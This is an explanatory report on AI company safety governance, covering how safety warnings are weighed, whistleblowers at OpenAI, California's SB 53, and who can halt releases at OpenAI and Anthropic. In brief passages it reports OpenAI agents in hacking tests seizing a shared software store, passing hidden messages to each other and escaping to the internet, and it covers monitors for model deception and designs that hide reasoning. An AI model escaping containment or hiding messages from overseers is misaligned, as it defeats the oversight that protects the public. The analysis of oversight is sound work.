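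A record of false alarms also makes a new warning easier to dismiss. Foam had been breaking off and hitting shuttles for years, usually causing only damage that could be repaired on the ground, and managers had stopped seeing it as a serious threat. Engineers made a similar mistake when their computer model predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. They discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage. But it had done so in tests with far smaller pieces, and past overestimates are a good reason to discount a warning only if the new case resembles the old ones.

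When nobody has agreed beforehand what would justify approving a safety request, the person making it has to guess. Rocha's team could not define a "mandatory need", the staff on call at OpenAI had to judge whether an alarm was serious enough to stop a test, and the Superalignment team could not show how far its budget fell short.

Requests can also fail when it is unclear who has the authority to approve them. No shuttle manager took responsibility for the team assessing the damage, so the team had no obvious person to persuade. At Meta, Li left Clegg's request to Zuckerberg, who had not answered the first one. In such cases a request can fail without anyone refusing it, which leaves the person who made it with no decision to appeal.

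An executive who approves a safety request also faces the consequences immediately. The launch slips, a competitor gets ahead and customers complain, while the harm is months away, may fall on someone else and might never happen. If the delay works, nobody sees the accident it prevented. OpenAI did pause some of its training in the summer of 2026, but by then harm had already occurred.

### When a delay is worth its cost

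None of this means that every refusal is wrong. Suppose a delay costs a company $50 million and would avert a harm of $5 billion if the model is dangerous. The delay pays when the probability of danger is higher than

$50 million ÷ $5 billion = 1%.

The harder part is to know what probability a warning implies. Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous. The safety team's test flags 90% of the dangerous ones, but it also flags 20% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 launches, the results would look like this:

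| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe model | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 214 | 786 | 1,000 |

Of the 214 warnings, 18 are correct, so a model that triggers a warning has about an 8.4% chance of being dangerous. The expected harm from launching it is about 0.084 × $5 billion, or $420 million. The company should pay $50 million to avoid that harm, even though about eleven in twelve warnings are false.

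If the possible harm were $500 million, the threshold would be 10% and the expected harm about $42 million, so an executive could defend a decision to launch. With these figures, a warning justifies the delay if the harm would be more than about $600 million.

Given the same numbers, a sensible executive can come to distrust a useful test. After five warnings and five delays, there is about a 64% chance that all five warnings were false alarms. In that case, the executive has spent $250 million on delays that prevented no harm, and the sixth warning will seem less credible even though it is as reliable as the first.

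The result depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of AI models are dangerous, and nobody knows the true rate. If it were only 0.2%, a model that triggered a warning would have about a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, and the delay would fall just short of being worthwhile. An executive and a head of safety could agree about the test, the costs and the possible harm, and still disagree about the launch because they assumed different rates. They would do better to argue about those rates than about whether the safety team is being alarmist.

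The calculation also assumes that waiting removes the danger. If engineers have only an even chance of fixing the fault in the time available, the threshold doubles to 2%, and the delay would still be worth it at 8%.

The decision can depend on whose losses the company counts. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the $5 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public would bear the rest. The company's own expected loss would be about $42 million, less than the cost of the delay. A chief executive who considered only the company's accounts would launch, leaving the public with an expected loss of about $380 million. Directors of a public benefit corporation are supposed to take the public's loss into account.

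Even when it is reasonable to refuse a delay, it can be unreasonable to refuse further investigation. In the earlier example of a $500 million harm, an 8% chance of danger was too low to justify waiting. If the company runs a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes its errors independently, and that test also flags the model, the chance of danger rises to about 29%, well above the 10% threshold. An executive who would launch despite the first warning should therefore be willing to pay for the second test if it costs little. Ham's decision seems hardest to defend on this point, because the engineers were asking for a photograph, not for Columbia to come home early.

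### What triggers agreed in advance can fix

A trigger is a rule, set in advance, that a certain result leads to a certain action, much like a threshold in a safety framework. In the example above, the company could decide in January to hold back any flagged model with a possible harm above $600 million until it is repaired, so nobody would have to win the argument for delay in June.

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the Hugging Face attack. Its monitors now look for signs that a model is cheating, deceiving people or getting around security, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most serious alerts go to people on call at any hour. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed proof that the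 test was safe to continue, whereas at the time they needed a reason to stop it.

The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert. A similar default could help with requests for staff. For example, a request the chief executive had not answered in 30 days could go to the board's safety committee.

Sometimes a company can make a safety check routine, so that nobody has to request it. The accident board recommended that NASA be required to take pictures of every shuttle in orbit. Under that rule, engineers would not have had to show a mandatory need for the pictures, and managers would not have had to ask who wanted them.

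Promises of resources need the same precision. OpenAI could have promised its Superalignment team at least 5% a year of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, and reported the amount the team received to the board every quarter. The team would have known within months whether it was getting its share, and executives who wanted to give it less would have had to explain why.

### What they cannot fix

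A trigger works only if people apply it. NASA already had a procedure for events outside its normal experience, and the contractor classified the foam strike as one. The engineers studying the strike should then have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and managers in charge, but they never did. NASA's rules also required the Mission Management Team to meet every day of a flight, but it met only five times in 16 days.

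People can also obey a trigger without understanding what set it off. In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused the shared software store to crash. Staff found that the agents had taken control of the store, so they shut it down and blocked the weakness the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that the agents had been leaving each other messages. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents got back on the internet through a different weakness. A rule requiring staff to stop would not have helped much, because they had already stopped. They also needed a rule about what they had to know before starting again.

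Frequent false alarms make any trigger harder to keep in place. The test in the example would hold up one safe launch in five, and managers who lose $50 million each time will want to raise the threshold. They may be right if the test is poor. But they should make that decision between launches, using the full record, including the dangerous models the test caught. OpenAI's rule has a similar weakness, since a tired engineer with 30 minutes to clear an alert may be too quick to call it false.

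Finally, some concerns don't produce a measurement that could trigger a rule. The two OpenAI employees were worried about poor monitoring, and a company that monitors its models poorly will get fewer alerts. An executive still has to read an email like theirs and decide what to do.

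## What happens to staff who go past their managers

An employee whose manager has put off acting on her warning can drop the matter or take it to someone else. Before she chooses, she will probably look at what happened to the last colleague who went over a manager's head. Few people do this, so she may know of only one or two cases, and each will strongly influence her decision.

The cases an employee hears about are likely to be the ones that ended badly. Suppose 20 employees use a company's hotline in a year, and the company fixes 19 of the problems but dismisses the employee who reported the twentieth. The 19 successes stay confidential, partly to protect the people who complained, but everyone notices the dismissal. Staff will then overestimate the danger of speaking up, and the company can't easily correct them without breaking confidences.

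Colleagues may stop speaking up even if the company had an excellent reason for the dismissal, because they respond to why they think it happened. An employer with good evidence of misconduct therefore has a strong interest in showing it, although privacy and the risk of a lawsuit often make this difficult.

### Directors, regulators, safety organisations and the press

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. An employee's protection depends on what she reports and whom she tells.

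Directors are part of the company, so an employee who tells one a company secret is not normally revealing it to an outsider. A director can also question the chief executive or ask for a vote. But general employment law doesn't stop a private company from dismissing an employee just because she annoyed an executive by going to the board.

Employees who go to a regulator have the strongest protection. California has long barred companies from punishing any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency. Federal law also gives immunity to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. These rules are much less useful to someone worried about a dangerous but legal AI model.

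An outside safety organisation such as METR may understand the problem better than a director or regulator, but American law treats it much like any other outsider. An employee therefore needs the company's permission to share confidential information with it. That permission may cover talking to one of the organisation's researchers about a single investigation and nothing else, so an employee can easily share something without permission by mistake.

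Employees have the least protection when they talk to journalists, who can put the most pressure on a company. The US constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers. European whistleblowing law, which covers breaches of the EU's AI Act, goes further and can protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed or when the public faces imminent danger.

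### The tester who approached a director

Nathan Labenz was a customer of OpenAI, not an employee. His company, Waymark, received early access to GPT-4 in August 2022. As he recounts in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), he then joined the red team, a group of outsiders who looked for dangerous behaviour before the launch. He tested the model for two months, 80 hours a week, without pay.

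The early version tried to do whatever a user asked. When Labenz posed as someone who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. OpenAI later gave him a version that was supposed to refuse unsafe requests, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. Labenz still supported the launch of GPT-4 because he thought the benefits would far outweigh the harm. He was more worried about its successors. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for releasing the model, and the company would not tell him.

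Friends in AI safety research suggested that Labenz talk to a director. The director he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Another tester told OpenAI what Labenz was doing, and the company removed him from the red team for talking to people outside it. When the director enquired, OpenAI's staff told her not to trust him. She thanked Labenz and said she would handle the matter internally.

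This is only Labenz's account. OpenAI's stated reason for removing him seems to have been true, since he had discussed an unreleased model with friends. But the director judged his credibility by asking the people he was complaining about. She could have asked for access to GPT-4 and tried a few dangerous requests herself, without needing to settle whether he was trustworthy.

Labenz considered going to a newspaper or a member of Congress, but decided to wait. Weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had seen, and he gave the company the benefit of the doubt. Although he was an unpaid volunteer with no job to lose, he kept quiet for another year, partly because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI.

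### Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he sent it to some of the directors. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that this angered management and that human resources gave him a formal warning.

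OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He told Patel that he had removed a sensitive detail before sharing it, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned again. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and disputed his description of the company's security.

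These accounts conflict over the memo, but the dismissal could have had two causes. Sharing the document gave OpenAI a reason it could defend, and his approach to the board may have made executives less willing to forgive him. To tell whether it did, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar documents but never wrote to a director.

### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

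In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. He later said his shares had been worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

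Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained such terms and carried his signature. Chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove he lied. OpenAI dropped the terms that month and released most former employees from their promises.

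A threat like this can deter people from speaking even if the company never carries it out. For someone with $2 million in shares who thinks there is a 5% chance of losing them, the expected cost of speaking publicly is $100,000. The secrecy clause made the problem worse by keeping current employees from learning what they would have to sign when they left.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them did not give their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while nobody yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

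- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics financially;
- to create an anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks in public, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publicly reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

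The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves whether the other channels had failed. But the signatories agreed that staff should use an adequate anonymous channel first and should not reveal secrets unnecessarily. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

### The dismissals of October 2026

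OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni studied how people can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the working notes it writes while solving a problem. Both also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, Korbak as METR's technical contact. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. She also coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

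In the months before the dismissals, staff at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that would do more reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a director and a senior executive. He told the Hindustan Times that he had also shared it with Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to speak to him.

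On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the article "confused". OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security investigators questioned several employees, including these three. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

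According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' conversations with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings at 2 pm and dismissed them. The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

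Each researcher reports hearing a different reason for being fired. Korbak says it was the way he communicated with METR, and Balesni says it was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Wang says OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department had not. She says she opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what the company objected to.

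#### The letter and OpenAI's reply

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. They denied being the source for The Information and said the article had damaged their efforts to persuade companies to agree on limits to such designs. They also wrote that rumours about a shared board-level memo were circulating at OpenAI, and that nobody had raised this with them.

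They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit embedded evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion between its staff and outside safety researchers. They particularly wanted clear rules for such contacts, arguing that if behaviour that was normal one month could cost people their jobs the next, everyone would have to guess where the limits were.

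OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, the day after the researchers published their letter. In a statement printed by Financial Express, they attributed the dismissals to violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and said the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It has also said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

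#### What neither side has shown

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying little. For example, a detailed account might reveal the leaked secret, and a public accusation could lead to a defamation suit. These are weaker reasons for not telling the three people concerned, who already knew the secrets and say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI could also publish its rules on outside contacts as they stood in September, which would let readers judge how clear the policies were without revealing anything about its models.

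The researchers have not shown that OpenAI dismissed them for their views on safety. Their case rests on the timing, the vague reasons given for the dismissals and their own denials, and nobody can now check the deleted messages. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, which is reasonable for private conversations. But an employee working on a sensitive investigation should expect his employer to want a record, and keeping one would have protected him better.

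Criticism alone seems an unlikely reason for the dismissals. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in favour of pacing, and Altman later endorsed the idea. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad that he was allowed to say so. However, the three who were dismissed had also worked closely with outsiders, some of whom had just helped to produce an embarrassing report about the company.

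A third possibility is that investigators under pressure to find a leaker came across unapproved conversations and assumed the worst. Balesni has written that part of him wishes it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported. This would explain much of what is publicly known, but not the further breach of trust, if there was one.

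#### No public answer from the committee

The Safety and Security Committee appears not to have replied publicly by early December 2026. The research leaders' statement cannot stand in for a reply from the committee, because the leaders belong to the management whose decision the letter questioned. The committee could have read the investigators' file, heard the three researchers and announced whether the evidence justified dismissal, without publishing the evidence. It may have done some of this privately, but employees deciding whether to trust it with a concern could not know that.

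Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The deadline was 13 November, and no reply seems to have become public.

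Korbak says that former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Still, the dismissals have probably had some such effect. The terms for Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, may add to the fear. Apollo's staff may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, and formal conversations must be documented, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). A record would help an employee whom OpenAI later accused of saying too much, but it will also make nervous employees say less.

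### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, has given some AI employees special protection since January 2026. It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the most capable models may not punish these employees, or use contracts to silence them, when they report certain dangers to any of the following:

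- the state attorney general or a federal authority;
- someone with authority over them at the company;
- another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangerous abilities. She doesn't have to show that the danger is illegal, a requirement that was one of the main weaknesses of older whistleblower laws.

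Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, they must update the person who made a report on how the investigation is progressing. At least once a quarter, they must share reports and responses with officers and directors, except that they need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. The quarterly requirement prevents a manager from permanently keeping a report from the board. But at Larkfield, the invented company, the head of safety had 12 days before the launch, so a quarterly update could easily have come too late.

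The act also helps employees when an employer had more than one motive. An employee who sues has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. If a case like Aschenbrenner's arose today, OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed the employee for sharing the document even if he had never contacted the board.

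SB 53 is much less certain to help the three researchers dismissed in 2026. It does not list METR or Redwood as recipients. Balesni's conversation with a director might qualify, but a proposal for the whole industry to avoid certain designs is not obviously a report of a specific danger at OpenAI. The strongest claim would come from someone who had told an executive that a particular model posed a catastrophic risk and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal.

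The act also does little to protect an outside tester such as Labenz, who was not an employee, or an engineer who notices a danger but whose job doesn't include managing these risks. It does not protect a covered employee who goes to a newspaper. It also does not cover smaller harms, unless the company has broken the act, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework.

### What the companies promise

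Company policies could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation against people who report possible breaches of law or company policy in good faith, and confirms that employees may go to government agencies. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

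Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had forbidden criticism of the company, and said it would not enforce those clauses. It now promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy that such agreements will not stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns, and it also has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches.

Anthropic also tells its employees to share information with METR's embedded staff, except on subjects such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models), where it says the risk of leaks is high. An employee there can talk to METR much more confidently than one who has to guess what the company allows. But if, like Balesni, she feared that a new design would hide a model's reasoning, she would have to leave out the technical details that would best explain her concern.

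OpenAI has said it strongly agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' letter. Its November terms for outside assessors set rules for talking to employees during assessments, but the company does not appear to have published equivalent rules for informal contacts with safety researchers, which were the letter's main subject.

### Confidentiality against disclosure

The best argument for strict confidentiality is that a leak can make AI more dangerous. If one company's technique for making models stronger but harder to monitor leaks, its competitors may copy it. Pachocki raised this concern after the Astra article. An employee who told a journalist about such a technique could start a race to adopt it, even if the employee meant to prevent one.

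Individual judgement also works badly when many people know the same secret. Suppose 1,000 employees know about a new design, and each has only a 0.1% chance of deciding in a given year that the public must hear about it. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If one employee in 1,000 thinks a secret should come out, it probably will, even if the other 999 disagree. The most alarmed employee makes the decision, and that person may be mistaken. Companies that expect this will share information with fewer people, which leaves fewer employees able to notice a problem.

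The case for disclosure starts with the company's power to decide what is confidential. Executives who have put off a concern can use that power to keep the evidence for it secret, and so judge their own conduct. Most of the people a dangerous model could harm are outside the company and have no vote on its board. A regulator may be unable to act if the dangerous conduct is legal, and if the directors have already accepted the risk, an internal report just returns the concern to them. An employee in that position may be the only person both able and willing to warn the public.

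Outsiders seldom need to know how a new technique works, but they may need to know that safety staff objected to it, that a test failed or that nobody monitored an experiment. An employee can usually explain such things without helping a competitor. A company could therefore keep its technical designs strictly secret and still let staff speak freely about its safety decisions. Some cases would remain difficult because the design itself may be the danger.

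For those cases, a company could agree in advance on an outside recipient, such as a government office or an evaluator like METR, that may hear everything but must keep technical secrets. An employee could then get an independent opinion without deciding alone what the public should know. The recipient would need the right to go to the board and to say publicly that the company had ignored a serious concern. A company would probably accept this only if it trusted the recipient not to leak, and Anthropic's exclusion of model architectures suggests this trust is still limited.

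Companies could also require the board's safety committee to review the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a safety concern. The committee would see the evidence before the employee lost her job, and she would receive the reasons in writing. The main risk is that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a complaint to protect herself. Directors would spend some time reviewing a few weak complaints, but they would learn why the company was dismissing its safety staff.

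## Who has the power to halt a release or a training run

An employee who takes a safety concern past her managers hopes to find someone who can stop the launch. Whoever that is needs four things:

- legal authority, meaning that a law, contract or company rule lets them order a halt;
- timely information, so that they learn of the problem while there is still something to stop;
- independence from the people who gain if the work goes ahead;
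- the ability to survive the reaction, so that the order stays in force, and they stay in office, once executives, employees and investors have responded.

OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of them lost their board seats in the reaction that followed. At Larkfield, the invented company, the safety committee may have had the authority to stop the launch, but it first read about the problem 20 days after the model went on sale.

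Halting a training run is harder than halting a release, which has a date and papers written by staff. A training run happens inside the company, can last for months and may change along the way, so directors often have no point at which they would expect to approve it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up this committee in May 2024. It could only make recommendations, and its members included Altman, the chief executive, who was helping to review his own company's work. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee without him. Zico Kolter became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee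 could delay a release "until safety concerns are resolved".

At that point, the power depended on OpenAI's board, which could have taken it back. The October 2025 restructuring gave the power a firmer basis. Under an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A committee that could act only when a model crossed a threshold could not stop a release if the company had set the threshold badly or had not thought of the danger.

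OpenAI must also give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear disputes about the agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same conditions. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told KPBS (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

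The agreement expressly mentions halting releases but not training runs. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so it could argue that a pause in training is a safety measure. A separate contract is supposed to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, has pointed out that OpenAI has not published that contract or explained which actions it covers.

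#### Information and staff

Kolter is an observer on the company's board and receives whatever its directors receive, so he would not learn about a failed test this way if executives did not tell the directors. The committee can ask for information itself, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff.

OpenAI's foundation could fix this fairly easily. Under the California agreement, the company must lend the foundation the staff it reasonably needs, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Two or three engineers who worked for the committee and read test results as they came in would help it more than another formal power would.

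#### Shared directors

Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the foundation's board, so he has no duties as a director of the company. When Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, every other foundation director also sat on the company's board. The campaign noted that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards that summer, ran businesses that were significant OpenAI customers.

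Both states had required a second foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee in September, a few weeks before the deadline. California's text requires "at least one current" director of the nonprofit, which, read literally, could mean someone who was already on its board in October 2025. Delaware's condition is simpler, and Christiano clearly meets it.

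Christiano is also unusually worried for a director of an AI company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. In 2023 he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

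If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve on the committee, they can outvote Kolter and Christiano. All three would also be directors of the company, whose charter forbids directors to consider stockholders' profits when they decide safety questions. That rule reduces the conflict of interest in law, but in practice, Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

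#### The delays Kolter described

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions before a final review had held up other models. He also said nobody had pushed back.

This means at least two models were delayed because directors asked. But nobody has published which models, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. A week's delay to a minor model would reveal little about how executives would react if the committee held back the company's most important product for three months.

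Even then, the committee could probably defend a delay more easily than the old board could defend Altman's dismissal. A delayed launch does not force employees to choose between the directors and the chief executive, and outside investors have no vote on who sits on the foundation's board. The larger risk is that the other directors lose patience with the committee.

At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He did not mention the foundation's oversight of safety, which is its main power over the company. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee.

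### Anthropic's directors, trustees and founders

No published rule appears to give an Anthropic committee the same power to halt a release. Anthropic's board could order a halt by majority vote, because Delaware law gives directors general authority over a company. The four directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could therefore stop a launch against the wishes of the other three, but only if all four agreed.

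Anthropic's trust cannot stop a launch itself. The company describes the trust's job as selecting directors and advising the board and company leaders. If the directors ignored the trustees' advice, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected, but that would be a drastic step to take just to delay a product.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston records that the trust chose Narasimhan in April 2026, and that Anthropic then announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. Narasimhan and Liddell have run or advised very large organisations, but unlike Kolter and Christiano, neither is an AI researcher. Mowshowitz, who read the company's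 stock market prospectus closely, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

#### Five classes of shares

Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of shares:

- Class A shares are the ones the public can buy, and each carries one vote.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, which a company owned by the seven co-founders holds.
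- Class T gives the trust its power to elect and remove directors.
- Class E gives employees other than the founders a vote on a few special matters.
- Class N is mainly for business partners such as Google and Amazon, and normally carries no vote.

Classes F, T and E carry no right to profits, NDTV Profit reported.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders can therefore decide any ordinary stockholder vote. Dario Amodei cannot control the company without the support of three co-founders.

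The founders are much less independent than the trustees. Each founder holds more than 240 million Class A shares, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* says the company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, so the company does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee.

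#### Who can overrule the trust

Under the design Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker emphasises that any change to the structure would be hard, because several parties would have to agree. Both can be right, since outside investors could hardly change the trust, but the founders could if most of the staff supported them.

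There is a reasonable case for such an override, because the trustees could misjudge a danger or misuse their position, and nobody outside the trust could otherwise correct them. But the founders and employees could lose a great deal of money if the company stops selling its best model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gives employees Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more influence to people with less to gain personally, although a lower share price would also leave their charities with less money.

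Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share and the Class E shares will disappear, and the trust will then be the strongest body in the company. The board will also split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which will make hostile takeovers harder.

#### Could 2023 happen again?

During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, disagreed. Discussing whether people might see a repeat, she told TheWrap, "Yes, I think we could."

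Israel's answer was more convincing in 2023, when the trust elected one of five directors. Directors it has elected now form a majority, which is enough to dismiss the chief executive. If they did, employees with valuable shares might react much as OpenAI's did. But Anthropic has warned investors in its prospectus that its mission could lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities, so a halt for safety would surprise them less.

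### The pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic may still delay a model if it has a significant lead over its competitors, but it no longer promises to stop when a rival is close behind. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone.

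Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that, without a fixed point at which the company had to stop, the danger could grow gradually and never cause alarm.

Kaplan's argument works best against a pause of many months. A leading company could stop for three weeks to repair a safeguard without losing its position. Anthropic also judges for itself whether a rival is close enough to excuse it from stopping, which makes that judgement hard for outsiders to check.

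However, the old pledge was weaker than it sounded. An earlier version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous ability without equivalent protections. And because Anthropic could rewrite the policy, the pledge held only as long as the company's leaders chose to keep it. Still, the pledge made a decision to carry on more embarrassing and gave critics a specific broken promise to point to.

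The prospectus suggests that Anthropic is unlikely to pause for long on its own. According to Mowshowitz, the company will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't, but wants the whole industry to join any broader slowdown. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use its own models to speed up AI research. A director who proposed pausing that work would be opposing the company's central business plan.

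### The arrangements compared

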